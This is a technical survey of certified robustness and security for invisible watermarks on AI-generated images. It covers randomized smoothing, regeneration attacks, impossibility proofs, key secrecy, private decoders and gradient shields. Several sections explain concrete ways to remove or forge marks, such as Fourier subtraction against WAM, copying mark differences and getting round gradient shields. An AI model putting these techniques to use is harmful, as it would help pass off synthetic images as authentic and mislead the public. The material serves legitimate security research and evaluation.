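*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for Gaussian noise. The method works with any classifier f, such as a detector that outputs "marked" or "unmarked". It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image x, records the output of f, and repeats this many times. A smoothed detector then returns the most frequent output. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed detector, and f itself may be as fragile as before.

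A small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies slightly. The old and new distributions still largely overlap, so the share of "marked" outputs can't change much. The exact limit can be derived in five steps.

1. Let p be the probability that f outputs "marked" for a noisy copy of x, with p above one half. The attacker adds δ, and the copies now scatter around x + δ.
2. The worst possible f outputs "unmarked" exactly where copies of x + δ are most common relative to copies of x. For Gaussian noise, this ratio depends only on how far a copy lies in the direction of δ, so the worst f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
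3. Along that direction, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A share p of the copies of x lies on the "marked" side, which puts the boundary at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x. Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
4. The perturbation moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖. The share of copies on the "marked" side falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
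5. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

The norm is ℓ2, and R is the certified radius. Every other f with the same p is at least as robust as the one with the flat boundary, so the result holds for any network, however large.

Suppose σ is 0.1 and f outputs "marked" for 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies. The sample may overestimate p, so the calculation uses a lower confidence limit. At 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.9865. Φ⁻¹(0.9865) is 2.21, which gives a certified radius of 0.22.

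The number of copies limits the radius even for a perfect detector. If all 10,000 copies come out as "marked", the confidence limit is 0.9993 and the radius is 3.2σ, or 0.32. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to 3.8σ, and a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies, all marked.

More noise gives a larger radius but makes the network's task harder. On ImageNet photographs, the best classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained for a radius of 0.5 was correct on 67% of unaltered images and certifiably correct on 49%. Their best classifier for a radius of 3 managed only 44% and 12%. This tradeoff should be milder for a watermark, because the encoder can learn to write a mark that the decoder can read through noise.

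### Certifying bit accuracy

*Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extends smoothing from a single label to a message. For a given image and radius R, it gives lower and upper bounds on the bit accuracy after any perturbation smaller than R. If the lower bound for a marked image reaches the detection threshold, no such perturbation can evade the detector. If the upper bound for an unmarked image stays below the threshold, no such perturbation can forge the mark.

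They compare three ways to combine the noisy copies. The simplest takes a majority vote on each bit and gives each bit its own certified radius. The lower bound is the share of bits that are correct and have a radius of at least R. This bound is pessimistic because it counts every correct bit with a smaller radius as lost, although a single perturbation would have to flip them all at once.

Another method treats the positions of the 1s in the message as labels. It returns the positions that the decoder most often ranks among its highest logits, and certifies a minimum number of them as correct. For a 30-bit message with fifteen 1s, the method returns 15 positions. If 13 are certified as correct, the method has missed at most two 1s and returned at most two 0s in their place, so at least 26 bits match.

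The method that worked best computes the bit accuracy of each noisy copy and takes the median, instead of treating each bit separately. After any perturbation with a norm smaller than R, the median lies between the Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) percentiles of the original accuracies. For σ = 0.1 and R = 0.2, these are the 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles. With 10,000 noisy copies of a marked image, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about the 180th-lowest accuracy. If that copy has at least 25 of 30 matching bits, no perturbation with a norm below 0.2 can evade a detector with a threshold of 0.83. To rule out false detection of an unmarked image, the copy with the 180th-highest accuracy must have at most 24 matching bits.

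Jiang, Guo and colleagues tested this on HiDDeN with 30-bit messages and 128-by-128-pixel images. They trained separate networks for Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E, using 10,000 pictures from each generator, and tested them on 1,000 further pictures from each generator and 1,000 ordinary photographs per dataset. They counted the images without a certificate at each radius, which gives an upper limit on the detector's errors under any attack of that size.

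The median gave lower limits than the other two methods for both evasion and forgery. Jiang, Guo and colleagues attribute this to correlations between bits, which the median takes into account. Training the networks on Gaussian noise greatly reduced the limit for evasion and slightly reduced the one for forgery, at nearly the same image quality. A lower detection threshold helped against evasion but hurt against forgery. Because the main tests used 10,000 copies and a σ of 0.1, none of these certificates can have a radius above 0.32.

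Smoothing also helped in tests the certificate doesn't cover. As JPEG quality fell from 99 to 20, the original detector's miss rate on marked images rose to 25%, while the smoothed detector's stayed near zero. An attacker with query access still evaded the smoothed detector every time but needed larger perturbations for the same number of queries. The white-box tests included an adaptive attack that draws 100 noisy copies at each step and follows the gradient of the copy with the median accuracy. Averaging the gradients of many copies might have worked better, so the white-box results are weaker evidence than the certificate.

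The threshold of 0.83 came from the unsmoothed decoder. The median over noisy copies can behave differently on unmarked images, so a provider would have to measure the false-positive rate again.

### What a radius means for a picture

For an image with d pixel values between 0 and 1, a change with norm R has a PSNR of

10 · log₁₀(d) − 20 · log₁₀(R)

decibels. A radius of 1 corresponds to about 46.9 decibels at 128 by 128 pixels and about 65 decibels at 1024 by 1024. A change at 40 decibels, which is still hard to see, has a norm of 2.2 in the smaller image and 17.7 in the larger one.

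On this scale, the largest radius possible in the HiDDeN tests, 0.32, corresponds to 56.8 decibels. At that radius, a typical pixel value changes by less than half a step on the 0 to 255 scale. Rounding pixel values to save an image already causes a change with a norm of about 0.25. In the larger image, the change from rounding has a norm of about 2, so it falls outside a ball of radius 1, although it would hardly ever harm a watermark.

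A detector can obtain larger certified radii for large images by shrinking them first. If it averages blocks of 8 by 8 pixels to reduce an image from 1,024 pixels on a side to 128, the norm of any perturbation falls to an eighth or less. A certified radius of 0.32 for the small image then becomes 2.56 for the large one. But a 40-decibel change also has eight times the norm in the large image, so the certificate still covers only changes above 56.8 decibels. Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that images with more pixels remain recognisable under stronger noise and so allow a larger σ.

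Certifying a small image against every change at 40 decibels with 10,000 copies would require a σ of about 0.69. The decoder would then have to read the message through noise that typically shifts a pixel value by more than two thirds of the range from black to white.

### More noise needs a stronger mark

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* how much a mark has to grow to survive such noise. They apply the radius formula directly to the detector's two possible answers. Their networks are versions of HiDDeN and StegaStamp that hide 100 bits in 128-by-128-pixel images, and they use 100,000 noisy copies for each certificate.

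The table gives their PSNR measurements for StegaStamp on COCO photographs. The watermark's norm and the largest possible radius follow from the formulas above, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Noise σ | PSNR of marked images (dB) | Norm of the watermark | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30.8 | 6.4 | – |
| 0.10 | 27.2 | 9.7 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 24.0 | 14.0 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 19.9 | 22.4 | 1.91 |

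A radius of 1.91 gives useful protection, covering changes down to 41.3 decibels, but at that radius the watermark itself reduces the picture to 19.9 decibels. In every row, the mark is more than ten times as large as any change it is guaranteed to withstand. The radius cannot exceed the norm of the mark, since subtracting the mark is itself a perturbation.

On average, 99.57% of the marked images received a certificate across both schemes, two image collections and three noise levels, with no minimum radius specified. Because the average covers only marked images, a detector that accepted every image would reach 100%, so the figure means little without the smoothed detector's false-positive rate.

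The same work certifies small geometric changes by adding noise to the six numbers that describe an affine transformation, which can shift, rotate, stretch or shear a picture. With the strongest noise tested, 0.03, the largest possible radius is 0.11, equivalent to a rotation of about 4.6 degrees. Each certificate covers either changed pixel values or moved pixels, so it gives no guarantee for a picture that is both rotated and compressed.

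Training for robustness also made marks easier to copy. Zhang, Dong and colleagues took the difference between one marked StegaStamp image and its original and added it to another photograph. On COCO, the forged image had a bit accuracy of 68% without robust training and 95% with the strongest noise. The guarantee doesn't cover this attack, because adding an entire watermark changes the image by far more than the certified radius. An extra training penalty lowered the forgeries' bit accuracy from 77% to 69% in a comparison across both schemes that averaged 30 such differences. A real forger would have to estimate the original, and using an estimate weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

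### Limits of the norm and the cost

The ℓ2 norm of an edit doesn't measure how much people notice it. Brightening a picture of 128 by 128 pixels by 10 steps out of 255 is a mild edit with a norm of 8.7. Shifting the picture by a single pixel can also produce a large norm, because every edge moves. An attacker can therefore leave the certified ball without harming the picture, and the provider then depends on ordinary training and testing again.

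Smoothing also multiplies the computation needed for each check. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds per image to compute a certificate from 100,000 copies on a consumer graphics card. A decision without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. A watermarking provider could compute the certificate once, when it marks the image, and use fewer copies for later checks.

However, fewer copies leave more decisions uncertain. Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstains when the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of ordinary test images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can push an image towards a tied vote without leaving the certified ball. If the provider treats an abstention as "unmarked", the attacker evades the check even though the certificate is valid.

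A Lipschitz bound requires no sampling. A network has Lipschitz constant L if a change of norm r in the image never changes the output by more than L·r. Gesny and Giboulot apply this to forgery. If a forger has to move the output vector by 10 units and L is 50, the perturbation must have a norm of at least 0.2. Proving a small L for a large network is difficult, and Cohen and colleagues describe general Lipschitz bounds as very loose for expressive networks. Smoothing avoids this problem because Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ whatever the network, so it can't change by more than ‖δ‖/σ.

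*On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (2026) gives a similar bound for marks in a diffusion model's initial noise. The error in the recovered mark is at most the error without any attack plus L times the change to the image. L is the product of the constants for compressing the image, inverting the diffusion process and extracting the mark. If each constant were 10, L would be 1,000, and the bound would permit a large error after a tiny change, though it wouldn't prove that such an error occurs.

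### Noise as a way to remove marks

Regeneration, which adds noise and then removes it, usually moves an image outside the certified ball. At 128 by 128 pixels, a restored image at 30 decibels is 7 units away from the marked image, more than twenty times the certified radius of 0.32.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, describe an attack that converts a marked image into an embedding, adds Gaussian noise and reconstructs an image from the result. The embedding may be the pixels themselves or a compressed representation. The attacker needs only the marked image, not the detector or the name of the scheme. They prove that strong enough noise removes any mark that keeps the image within an ℓ2 distance Δ of the original.

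The proof compares two cases, one that starts with the marked image and one that starts with the original. Their embeddings are at most LΔ apart, where L measures how much of the mark the embedding preserves. After noise of standard deviation σ, the two clouds overlap. The restoration step uses only the noisy embedding, so it can't bring back evidence that the noise has destroyed. A detector with false-positive rate ε on restored unmarked images therefore recognises at most a share

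Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) + LΔ/σ)

of the restored marked ones. This is the smoothing calculation again. In a certificate, the overlap between the clouds protects the mark from a small change. Here, the mark is the small change, and the overlap hides it.

The guarantee therefore also requires a lot of noise. A watermark at 42 decibels in an image of 128 by 128 pixels has a norm of 1.76. If the attacker adds noise directly to the pixels, σ would have to be about 1.26 to guarantee that no detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 finds more than 1% of the marks. That is more than the whole range from black to white and would destroy most of the picture. Less noise is enough if the attacker adds it to an embedding that discards most of the mark. Real detectors also find fewer marks than the bound allows, because reaching the bound would require knowing the unmarked original.

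In the experiments, regeneration with moderate noise removed 98% of RivaGAN's marks and kept the PSNR above 30 decibels. The test called an image marked if at least 23 of 32 bits matched. This threshold is lenient, with a false-positive rate of about 1%, and a stricter one would have detected even fewer marks. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, the winning system in a watermark removal challenge at NeurIPS 2024 also used regeneration.

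A provider can respond by dropping the assumption that Δ is small. Zhao and colleagues suggest semantic marks such as Tree-Ring, which change the content of the generated picture and withstood their attack better. The marked and unmarked versions may then look like different pictures of the same subject, and the distance between them is too large for the theorem to be useful. This option exists only for generated images, since a photographer wouldn't accept a different photograph. A provider can also train marks to survive regeneration, as AdvMark does, but this gives no guarantee against regeneration models that weren't used in training.

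### Can any watermark be strong?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, make a broader argument that also covers semantic marks. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without a significant loss of quality. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has two abilities:

- The attacker can judge whether a changed output is still a good response to the original prompt.
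- The attacker can make random changes that preserve quality often enough, and a feasible number of these changes leads to an almost random choice among all good responses.

For an image, the attacker could repeatedly erase a small area, let a model fill it in, and keep the result only if the picture is still good. After enough rounds, the picture hardly depends on the original. It is then like any other good response to the prompt, so a detector with a low false-positive rate has to classify it as unmarked. A secret key doesn't help, because the attacker never uses the detector. The changes also take the picture outside any certified ball, so the attack's success doesn't contradict the certificates.

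Zhang, Edelman and colleagues removed the watermarks of three schemes for language models and of image schemes, including Stable Signature, with minor loss of quality. They expect the two abilities to become easier to obtain as models improve. Judging whether an image is good usually takes less skill than producing it, so an attacker may be able to use a weaker model than the one that made the image.

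The proof's weakest assumption is that the changes can reach all good responses in a feasible number of rounds. This is hard to check for images, and a successful attack on a few schemes doesn't establish it for every scheme. The attack also preserves the image's quality but not necessarily its content. For a prompt such as "a crowd in front of a parliament", it may end with a different crowd and building. An attacker who needs one particular scene has to reject such changes, which leaves fewer acceptable pictures, and a mark in the scene's main features might survive.

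A watermark may be useful even if a determined attacker can remove it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* points out that watermarks survive ordinary editing, such as recompressing a file or removing its metadata. Most people who share a generated picture don't try to erase its watermark.

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Goonatilake and colleagues, 2025) limits the attacker more explicitly. It studies how reliable a watermark can be when an attacker corrupts part of its encoded signal, and it counts damaged symbols instead of judging picture quality. In the paper's tests on the PRC watermark, the decoder failed consistently once about half of the recovered signs were wrong. Such a guarantee protects a picture only if ordinary edits and regeneration leave clearly fewer than half of the signs wrong.

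*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* presents a way to embed marks in a diffusion model's initial noise, with a proof of security against removal by attackers who can query the detector. The proof holds within a formal model of what the attacker can do. The evidence on regeneration, and on the scheme's resistance to noise and JPEG compression, comes from experiments.

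Both impossibility arguments concern erasing a mark, so neither rules out protection against forgery. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) describes a watermark that anyone could check but only the owner could apply. The owner computes an embedding that stays nearly the same under edits to the image, signs this embedding cryptographically, and hides both the embedding and the signature in the image. The detector verifies the signature and compares the hidden embedding with a new one computed from the image. The proof requires an embedding that remains stable under every permitted change and differs for other images. If a neural network computes the embedding, an attacker can look for adversarial perturbations against that network instead.

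## Secret keys, secret decoders and hidden gradients

Certificates and worst-case training are meant to keep a detector reliable even when an attacker knows everything about it. A provider can also withhold something the attacker needs. Designers in the 1990s and 2000s could publish their detection method because they kept a key secret. Providers of learned schemes mostly withhold the decoder itself, or answer queries in a way that reveals little about its gradients.

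### Robustness and security

Gesny and Giboulot compare the robustness and security of old and new watermarks, using definitions from a 2001 paper by Ton Kalker. A watermark is robust if the amount of information it carries falls gradually as the picture degrades. It is secure if unauthorised people have no access to the "raw watermarking channel", so they can't read, write or erase the mark directly. Compression tests robustness because it damages the mark by accident, while an adversarial perturbation tests security because the attacker targets the mark and leaves the picture almost intact.

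A mark can be secure without being robust. Suppose a provider raises or lowers each pixel value by one step, following a secret pattern of random signs, and later checks how well a picture matches that pattern. Someone with a single marked picture can hardly tell the pattern from ordinary noise, so they can't copy or subtract it. But if they shift the picture by one pixel, the detector compares each value with the sign meant for a neighboring pixel and fails to detect the mark. Similarly, outsiders can't forge PP-Mark's cryptographic receipt, but ordinary compression invalidates it.

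The Watermark Anything Model (WAM), a learned scheme from Meta that hides 32 bits, has the opposite problem. Gowal and colleagues tested eight watermarking models on 30 ordinary transformations. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, WAM's detector found 90.6% of the marked images on average. Only SynthID-O, the version of SynthID-Image that Google offers to partners, did better, at 99.98%.

Tarhini, Noirault and colleagues, in *Neural Watermarking*, removed and forged WAM's mark without gradients. They marked plain images of random colours and found that 99.6% of the mark's variance lay in one fixed mixture of red, green and blue. In that mixture, the mark repeated almost periodically across the picture. A Fourier transform, which breaks a picture into waves, turns such a pattern into a few bright spots. They measured the spots on 500 plain images marked with a known message and subtracted them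 from marked photographs. WAM's detector then found the mark in only about 25% of the photographs, at a PSNR above 35 decibels.

Forgery was even easier. The attack took the pattern from a single grey image, kept the strongest 40% of its values and added them to unmarked photographs. The detector accepted every photograph as watermarked, at an average PSNR of 46.2 decibels. WAM's encoder reaches about 36.9 decibels, so the forged marks were much fainter than genuine ones.

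Both attacks also worked when the pattern came from one marked photograph, which the researchers denoised to isolate the mark. About 20% of marked images remained detectable at 35 decibels, and forgeries passed at 45.6 decibels. The single-photograph version assumes all the images carry the same message. The researchers also chose the strength of the forged pattern by trial and error, which requires a detector, but any attacker can download WAM's.

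Tarhini and colleagues blame the missing secret key. In their view, training a network to make a robust mark that the detector can locate, without including anything secret, encourages it to settle on a simple repeating pattern. They cite a similar case in audio, where a filter between 1.0 and 1.2 kilohertz defeated a learned watermark called AudioSeal. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't train a version of WAM with a key, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the missing key from that of WAM's other design choices. Converting the pictures to greyscale, an ordinary edit, also removed WAM's mark from all 1,000 photographs, and colour changes were WAM's weakest category in the test by Gowal and colleagues too.

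### What a key protects

Kerckhoffs's principle, a 19th-century rule of cryptography, holds that a system should remain secure when everything about it except the key is public. Classical watermarks can follow this rule because the key determines the secret directions along which the encoder changes the picture. If a key leaks, the provider can quickly generate another and use it for all new pictures.

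The training method of HiDDeN and its successors doesn't include a key. The encoder and decoder learn a code that is stored in their weights, so the decoder's weights serve as both the algorithm and the key. Gesny and Giboulot consider the watermarking channel "fully compromised as soon as the detector is made public". If a provider's decoder leaks, the provider has to train new networks, which takes far longer than generating a new key.

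Encrypting the message before embedding it doesn't solve this problem. An attacker with the decoder can copy the encrypted bits into another picture without understanding them, or replace them with random bits to evade detection.

Fernandez and colleagues placed a watermark along a secret direction in the feature space of a public self-supervised network. This makes the watermark harder to forge but not to remove, because an attacker who scrambles the whole feature vector also removes its component along the secret direction. Tarhini and colleagues add that such feature spaces have relatively few dimensions, so attackers can remove or copy the watermark even though the key is secret.

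### Broken Arrows and two learned schemes

Gesny and Giboulot tested whether learned watermarks are an improvement over the older kind at all. They compared VideoSeal and TrustMark with Broken Arrows, which Teddy Furon and Patrick Bas published in 2008 and used in a public contest to remove watermarks. Broken Arrows works in four steps:

1. A public wavelet transform turns the picture into coefficients, each of which describes detail of a certain size at a certain place. The version in this comparison uses 60,492 of them.
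2. The secret key supplies 128 directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. Projecting the coefficients onto these directions gives a vector of 128 numbers.
3. The key also defines 50 cones in this 128-dimensional space. The encoder chooses the cone closest to the picture's vector and moves the vector as far inside it as the permitted change to the picture allows.
4. The detector flags a picture if its vector lies inside one of the cones.

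This scheme carries no message, so the researchers also turned the learned decoders into pure detectors. They kept the logits unrounded, whitened them and measured the angle θ between the vector of logits and the message, written as a vector of +1s and −1s. If the logits of unmarked images point in every direction equally often, the probability that one of them lies within θ of the line through the message is

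P = 1 − I(cos²θ; 1/2, (M − 1)/2)

where M is the number of logits and I is the regularised incomplete beta function, a standard function in statistics. For a false-positive rate of one in a million, VideoSeal's 256 logits need a cosine of at least about 0.30 and TrustMark's 100 logits one of about 0.46.

The test used 200 natural photographs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Gesny and Giboulot scaled every mark to exactly 42 decibels, set all detectors to a false-positive rate of one in a million and drew a new key for every image. All attacks were attempts at evasion.

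| What the attacker had | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge, including Broken Arrows' key | Gradient search with 250 steps for the learned schemes; the best attack by formula for Broken Arrows | Evasion near 60 dB for the learned schemes; 100% evasion only around 40 dB for Broken Arrows |
| Yes-or-no answers | Boundary search with 2,000 queries | Full evasion of Broken Arrows took nearly 15 dB more distortion |
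| No detector, but a substitute measure to guide the attack | The image-preference method, or regenerating the picture patch by patch | Broken Arrows was the most secure at 35 dB and above; VideoSeal was better at higher distortion |
| No feedback | Regeneration, or JPEG compression at quality 5 | Erasing any of the marks took distortion of 30 dB or worse |

#### Evasion with full knowledge

In pictures of this size, a mark at 42 decibels has an ℓ2 norm of about 14.1, while a perturbation at 60 decibels has a norm of about 1.8, an eighth of the mark's.

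The perturbations at 60 decibels change a typical pixel value by a quarter of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. Rounding the values to save the file would by itself reduce the PSNR to about 59 decibels, so a real attack would need a slightly larger but still invisible change. The result is best understood as a measure of how close the detector's boundary is to the marked picture.

The boundary of Broken Arrows lies much further away because its detector projects the picture onto fixed directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. A change of norm r can then move the projected vector by little more than r, so the attacker has to undo approximately what the encoder did. Gesny and Giboulot conclude that this construction rules out the blind spots found in trained networks.

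Broken Arrows comes close to the best possible result in this test, 42 decibels. That is the limit because restoring the unmarked original almost always evades detection. The reported figure of around 40 decibels must therefore be approximate, or the formula must be slightly less than optimal.

The attacker had the key, so the key can't explain this result. It would add protection against an attacker who didn't have it. Noise spread evenly over the 60,492 coefficients puts only about 0.2% of its energy into the 128 secret directions. The noise would need a norm about 22 times as large, which is 27 decibels more distortion, to move the vector as far as an attacker with the key does.

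#### Evasion with less access

The result for query access is harder to interpret. It surprised Gesny and Giboulot because the boundary of Broken Arrows is nearly flat, which should suit their attack. They found that the attack's starting points on the boundary were already further from the marked picture than those for VideoSeal. They suspect that the geometry of neural networks makes good starting points easier to find.

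The attack's search space is another possible cause. To save queries, the attack changed only the lowest 1.25% of spatial frequencies, roughly the bottom ninth of the range in each direction. Broken Arrows puts its mark in middle frequencies. Its 60,492 coefficients match three 142-by-142 bands, the size of the detail bands at the third level of the wavelet transform. These bands begin at about an eighth of the range, so the attack mostly missed the frequencies that carry the mark. Searching the bands that carry the mark might close part of the 15-decibel gap. More queries might also help, since the classical sensitivity attack needs a number of queries proportional to the size of the signal.

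Broken Arrows places its mark in middle frequencies, which hurt it in the other tests. Regenerating patches at half the resolution filtered out much of its signal. The image-preference method had no effect on Broken Arrows, while TrustMark was the most vulnerable to that method. With no feedback, VideoSeal was the most robust of the three, but only marginally better than Broken Arrows, and TrustMark didn't withstand the strong JPEG compression.

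#### Limits of the comparison

The comparison covers detection only, while VideoSeal and TrustMark were designed to carry long messages. It also leaves out cropping, rotation and shifting, which learned schemes are usually trained to withstand. Gesny and Giboulot argue that a provider can make any scheme resistant to these changes by dividing the picture into patches or realigning it before detection, but they didn't test this with Broken Arrows.

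Drawing a new key for every picture also favours Broken Arrows, because a provider would normally use one key for many pictures, which an attacker could collect. In 2009, Patrick Bas and Andreas Westfeld estimated a Broken Arrows key from 10,000 images marked with it, then removed the mark with little distortion. A classical key is therefore secure only if the provider changes it before marking too many pictures with it.

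### Keeping the decoder private

A provider of a learned scheme can treat the decoder's weights as the secret. Gowal and colleagues describe this approach for SynthID-Image. They mainly aim to make attacks without access to the weights too expensive to carry out at scale, which they consider more achievable than stopping a determined white-box attacker. They still try to defend against stronger attacks than they expect, because a decoder that withstands white-box attacks should also withstand weaker ones.

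The threat depends on how the provider deploys the system. Gowal and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- With internal use, the provider keeps the encoder and the decoder and controls every query.
- With a service for other companies, customers may obtain the same picture with and without its mark.
- With open models, anyone can download the encoder, the decoder or both.

They consider removal so easy against an open decoder that it is hardly worth treating as a threat, and they expect forgery to matter more. An open model can also endanger a private model from the same family, because an attacker can use the open one as a good surrogate.

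Keeping the decoder private lets the provider limit queries and replace the decoder when a new attack appears. The encoder is harder to replace because pictures it has already marked stay in circulation, and every later decoder has to recognise them. A new decoder must respond to the same patterns as the old one, so an attack on the old decoder may still work.

Gowal and colleagues add other defences to secrecy. Their training penalises marks that still work after someone copies them to a different picture. The same prompt and random seed should also always produce the same marked picture, because an attacker could otherwise generate two copies with different marks and compare them. To guard against forgery, they suggest storing an embedding of every generated picture. An embedding is a short numerical summary that changes little when the picture is edited. A picture would then count as genuine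 output only if it carried the right message and matched a stored embedding. However, the number of false matches grows with the database, so the provider would have to delete old entries.

Outsiders cannot verify much of this. The main published experiments report image quality and robustness to ordinary transformations, but not success rates for optimised attacks. Several attacks also remain possible when the decoder is private. Hu and colleagues evaded other schemes without access to the decoder or a detection service, and neither regeneration nor the image-preference method requires a decoder.

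Query access may also become unavoidable. The SynthID-Image paper describes a verification service for trusted testers, but in November 2025 Google began letting Gemini app users ask whether an image carries the watermark. The public can now see some of the detector's outputs, though its weights remain private.

### Publishing a second detector

A provider could keep the real decoder private and publish a different network that also recognises the mark. Anyone could run this surrogate without contacting the provider, while the real decoder would be used to settle disputes. Chloé Imadache, Eva Giboulot and Teddy Furon examined this idea in *Evaluating the security of public surrogate watermark detectors* (2025). Gesny and Giboulot cite that study to support the claim that learned detectors are brittle under both white-box and query attacks.

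The public network has two competing requirements. To be useful, it must agree with the private detector on ordinary pictures, including compressed and cropped ones. But it must disagree with the private detector on pictures optimised against the public network, or those attacks would work on the private detector too.

Transfer is a greater danger here than with surrogates that attackers train from scratch, because the public network has to read marks from the provider's encoder and so depends on the same patterns as the private decoder. Transfer still isn't certain. The overwrite attack on Stable Signature succeeded with a surrogate trained on images from the real encoder, but the surrogate classifiers in *WAVES* failed against the same scheme.

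Before releasing the public network, a provider could optimise perturbations against it and retrain the private decoder until it withstands them. This would protect the private decoder only from the kinds of perturbation the provider had tried.

Even if attacks don't transfer to the private detector, the public one is still vulnerable to white-box evasion and forgery. When an attack succeeds, everyone who relies on the public detector gets the wrong answer, and the provider can correct it with the private detector only if somebody asks. This arrangement would suit a court case better than a news story that spreads within hours.

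### Answers that mislead an attacker

A provider that answers queries can also alter the answers so that an attacker can't learn a useful gradient from them. *Decoder Gradient Shields* (An, Hua and colleagues, 2026) develops this defence for schemes in which the hidden watermark is a small image, such as a logo, and the decoder returns an image, which is plain white if the picture is unmarked. The paper extends a shorter version from 2025.

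The attacker in this setting trains a network R to remove the mark from any picture Y by minimising

‖D(R(Y)) − W₀‖² + ‖R(Y) − Y‖²

where D is the decoder and W₀ the plain white image. The second term keeps the picture close to the original. Without a defence, the attack made the decoded logo almost disappear, at an average PSNR of 38.0 decibels for photographs from which a network had removed rain and 29.6 decibels for images from Stable Diffusion.

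The simplest shield changes the decoder's output. Let Z be the true output and W the correct logo. If Z closely resembles W, with a correlation above 0.96, the service returns

Z* = W − P(Z − W)

where P multiplies each pixel of the difference by a small positive number. Suppose a pixel of the logo has the value 0.20 and the attacker's first changes have raised the decoder's output there to 0.22, a step towards white. With a factor of 0.0001, the service returns 0.199998. The value has moved slightly away from white, so the attacker's progress looks like a setback. An honest user sees the same logo as before.

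An attacker who knows about the shield can reverse the sign of the gradient. An and colleagues therefore draw different factors for each pixel and each query, so that the reversed gradient still points up to 90 degrees away from the true one. They also make the factors very small, so that an attacker who follows the gradient makes almost no progress.

Two other shields make small changes to the decoder's input or one of its inner layers. These changes are orthogonal to the gradient of the attacker's loss, so to a first approximation they don't alter the loss. They therefore preserve the output for honest users, but they disturb the gradient that an attacker computes through them. These shields take up to about 0.07 seconds per query, compared with about 0.0001 seconds for the simplest shield.

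In tests where the attacker could read gradients through the shielded decoder, the removal loss stayed near 0.01, compared with less than a millionth without the shield. The decoder still extracted the logo from every attacked image.

These tests don't show that the mark itself is any harder to remove. The unshielded decoder is as sensitive as before, and the shield only hides the way, like the defences of classifiers that later attacks defeated by working around misleading gradients. Several details suggest that an adaptive attack could do the same here:

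- A direction less than 90 degrees from the true gradient still reduces the loss if the steps are small enough. Sign reversal appears to have partly worked with factors between 0.00001 and 0.0001, since An and colleagues claim robustness against it only for smaller ones. The protection then comes from the tiny size of the gradient, which an attacker could multiply by a large constant.
- When the correlation falls below 0.96, the service returns the true output. An attacker could start from a heavily compressed copy on that side of the limit and work back towards the original picture with honest gradients.
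- The other two shields keep the attacker's loss almost correct. An attacker who compares the outputs for slightly different pictures, instead of differentiating through the shield, should see nearly the true differences and could average out the random errors.

The assumed access is also unusual. A real service would return an ordinary image file with 256 levels per colour. With factors of at most 0.0001, the shielded output differs from the logo by less than a twentieth of the rounding error, so the saved file would contain the exact logo and give the same information as a plain yes.

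Services that return only a yes or no already hide their gradients, and boundary searches still work against them. A shield is therefore most relevant to services that return detailed outputs, which could protect themselves more simply by returning less. An and colleagues also exclude attackers who train a surrogate and never query the decoder.

### The demand for public verification

All three defences restrict what outsiders can see, but much of a watermark's value depends on outsiders being able to check it. Journalists, platforms and courts may not want to rely on the company that made the picture. Researchers also need access to a detector to test the provider's claims.

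*Position* (2026), a paper on watermarks for 3D scenes, gives arguments for and against public decoders. Several methods in that field render a view of the scene and read the mark with a public image decoder such as HiDDeN. This makes results easy to reproduce and lets others stress-test the methods, but it also lets attackers optimise against the detector to erase or forge marks. The paper recommends that systems that need security avoid relying on a public detector, and that tests with a public detector include adaptive attacks.

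Its example is the Secure Digital Music Initiative, an industry group that invited the public to break its audio watermarks in 2000. The group kept its methods secret but offered an online service that judged submitted files, imitating the detector in a future music player. Researchers still defeated the watermarks. The case predates learned decoders, but it shows that keeping the method secret can fail when attackers can query the detector.

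European law increases the pressure for access to decoders. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as this is technically feasible. The list includes robustness but not security against an informed attacker.

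A voluntary code of practice is meant to explain how providers can comply. Under the first draft, which the European Commission published in December 2025, providers would combine metadata with an invisible watermark. They would also let the public check for marks free of charge, through either an interface or a publicly available detector. Later versions may differ. If a learned scheme has no key, publishing its detector would give every attacker white-box access.

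Returning to a classical key wouldn't make a published detector safe. The Broken Arrows detector needs the secret directions and cones, so a public version would have to contain them. Anyone could then add the watermark to other images, and someone trying to evade detection would have the full knowledge assumed in the white-box test.

Cryptographers solve the corresponding problem for documents with two keys, one secret for signing and one public for checking. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* defines a watermark of this kind. The provider marks a picture x with the secret key sk, and anyone can run the detector with the public key pk. The scheme is robust if, for every permitted change T,

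Pr[Detect(pk, T(Watermark(sk, x))) = true] ≥ 1 − ε

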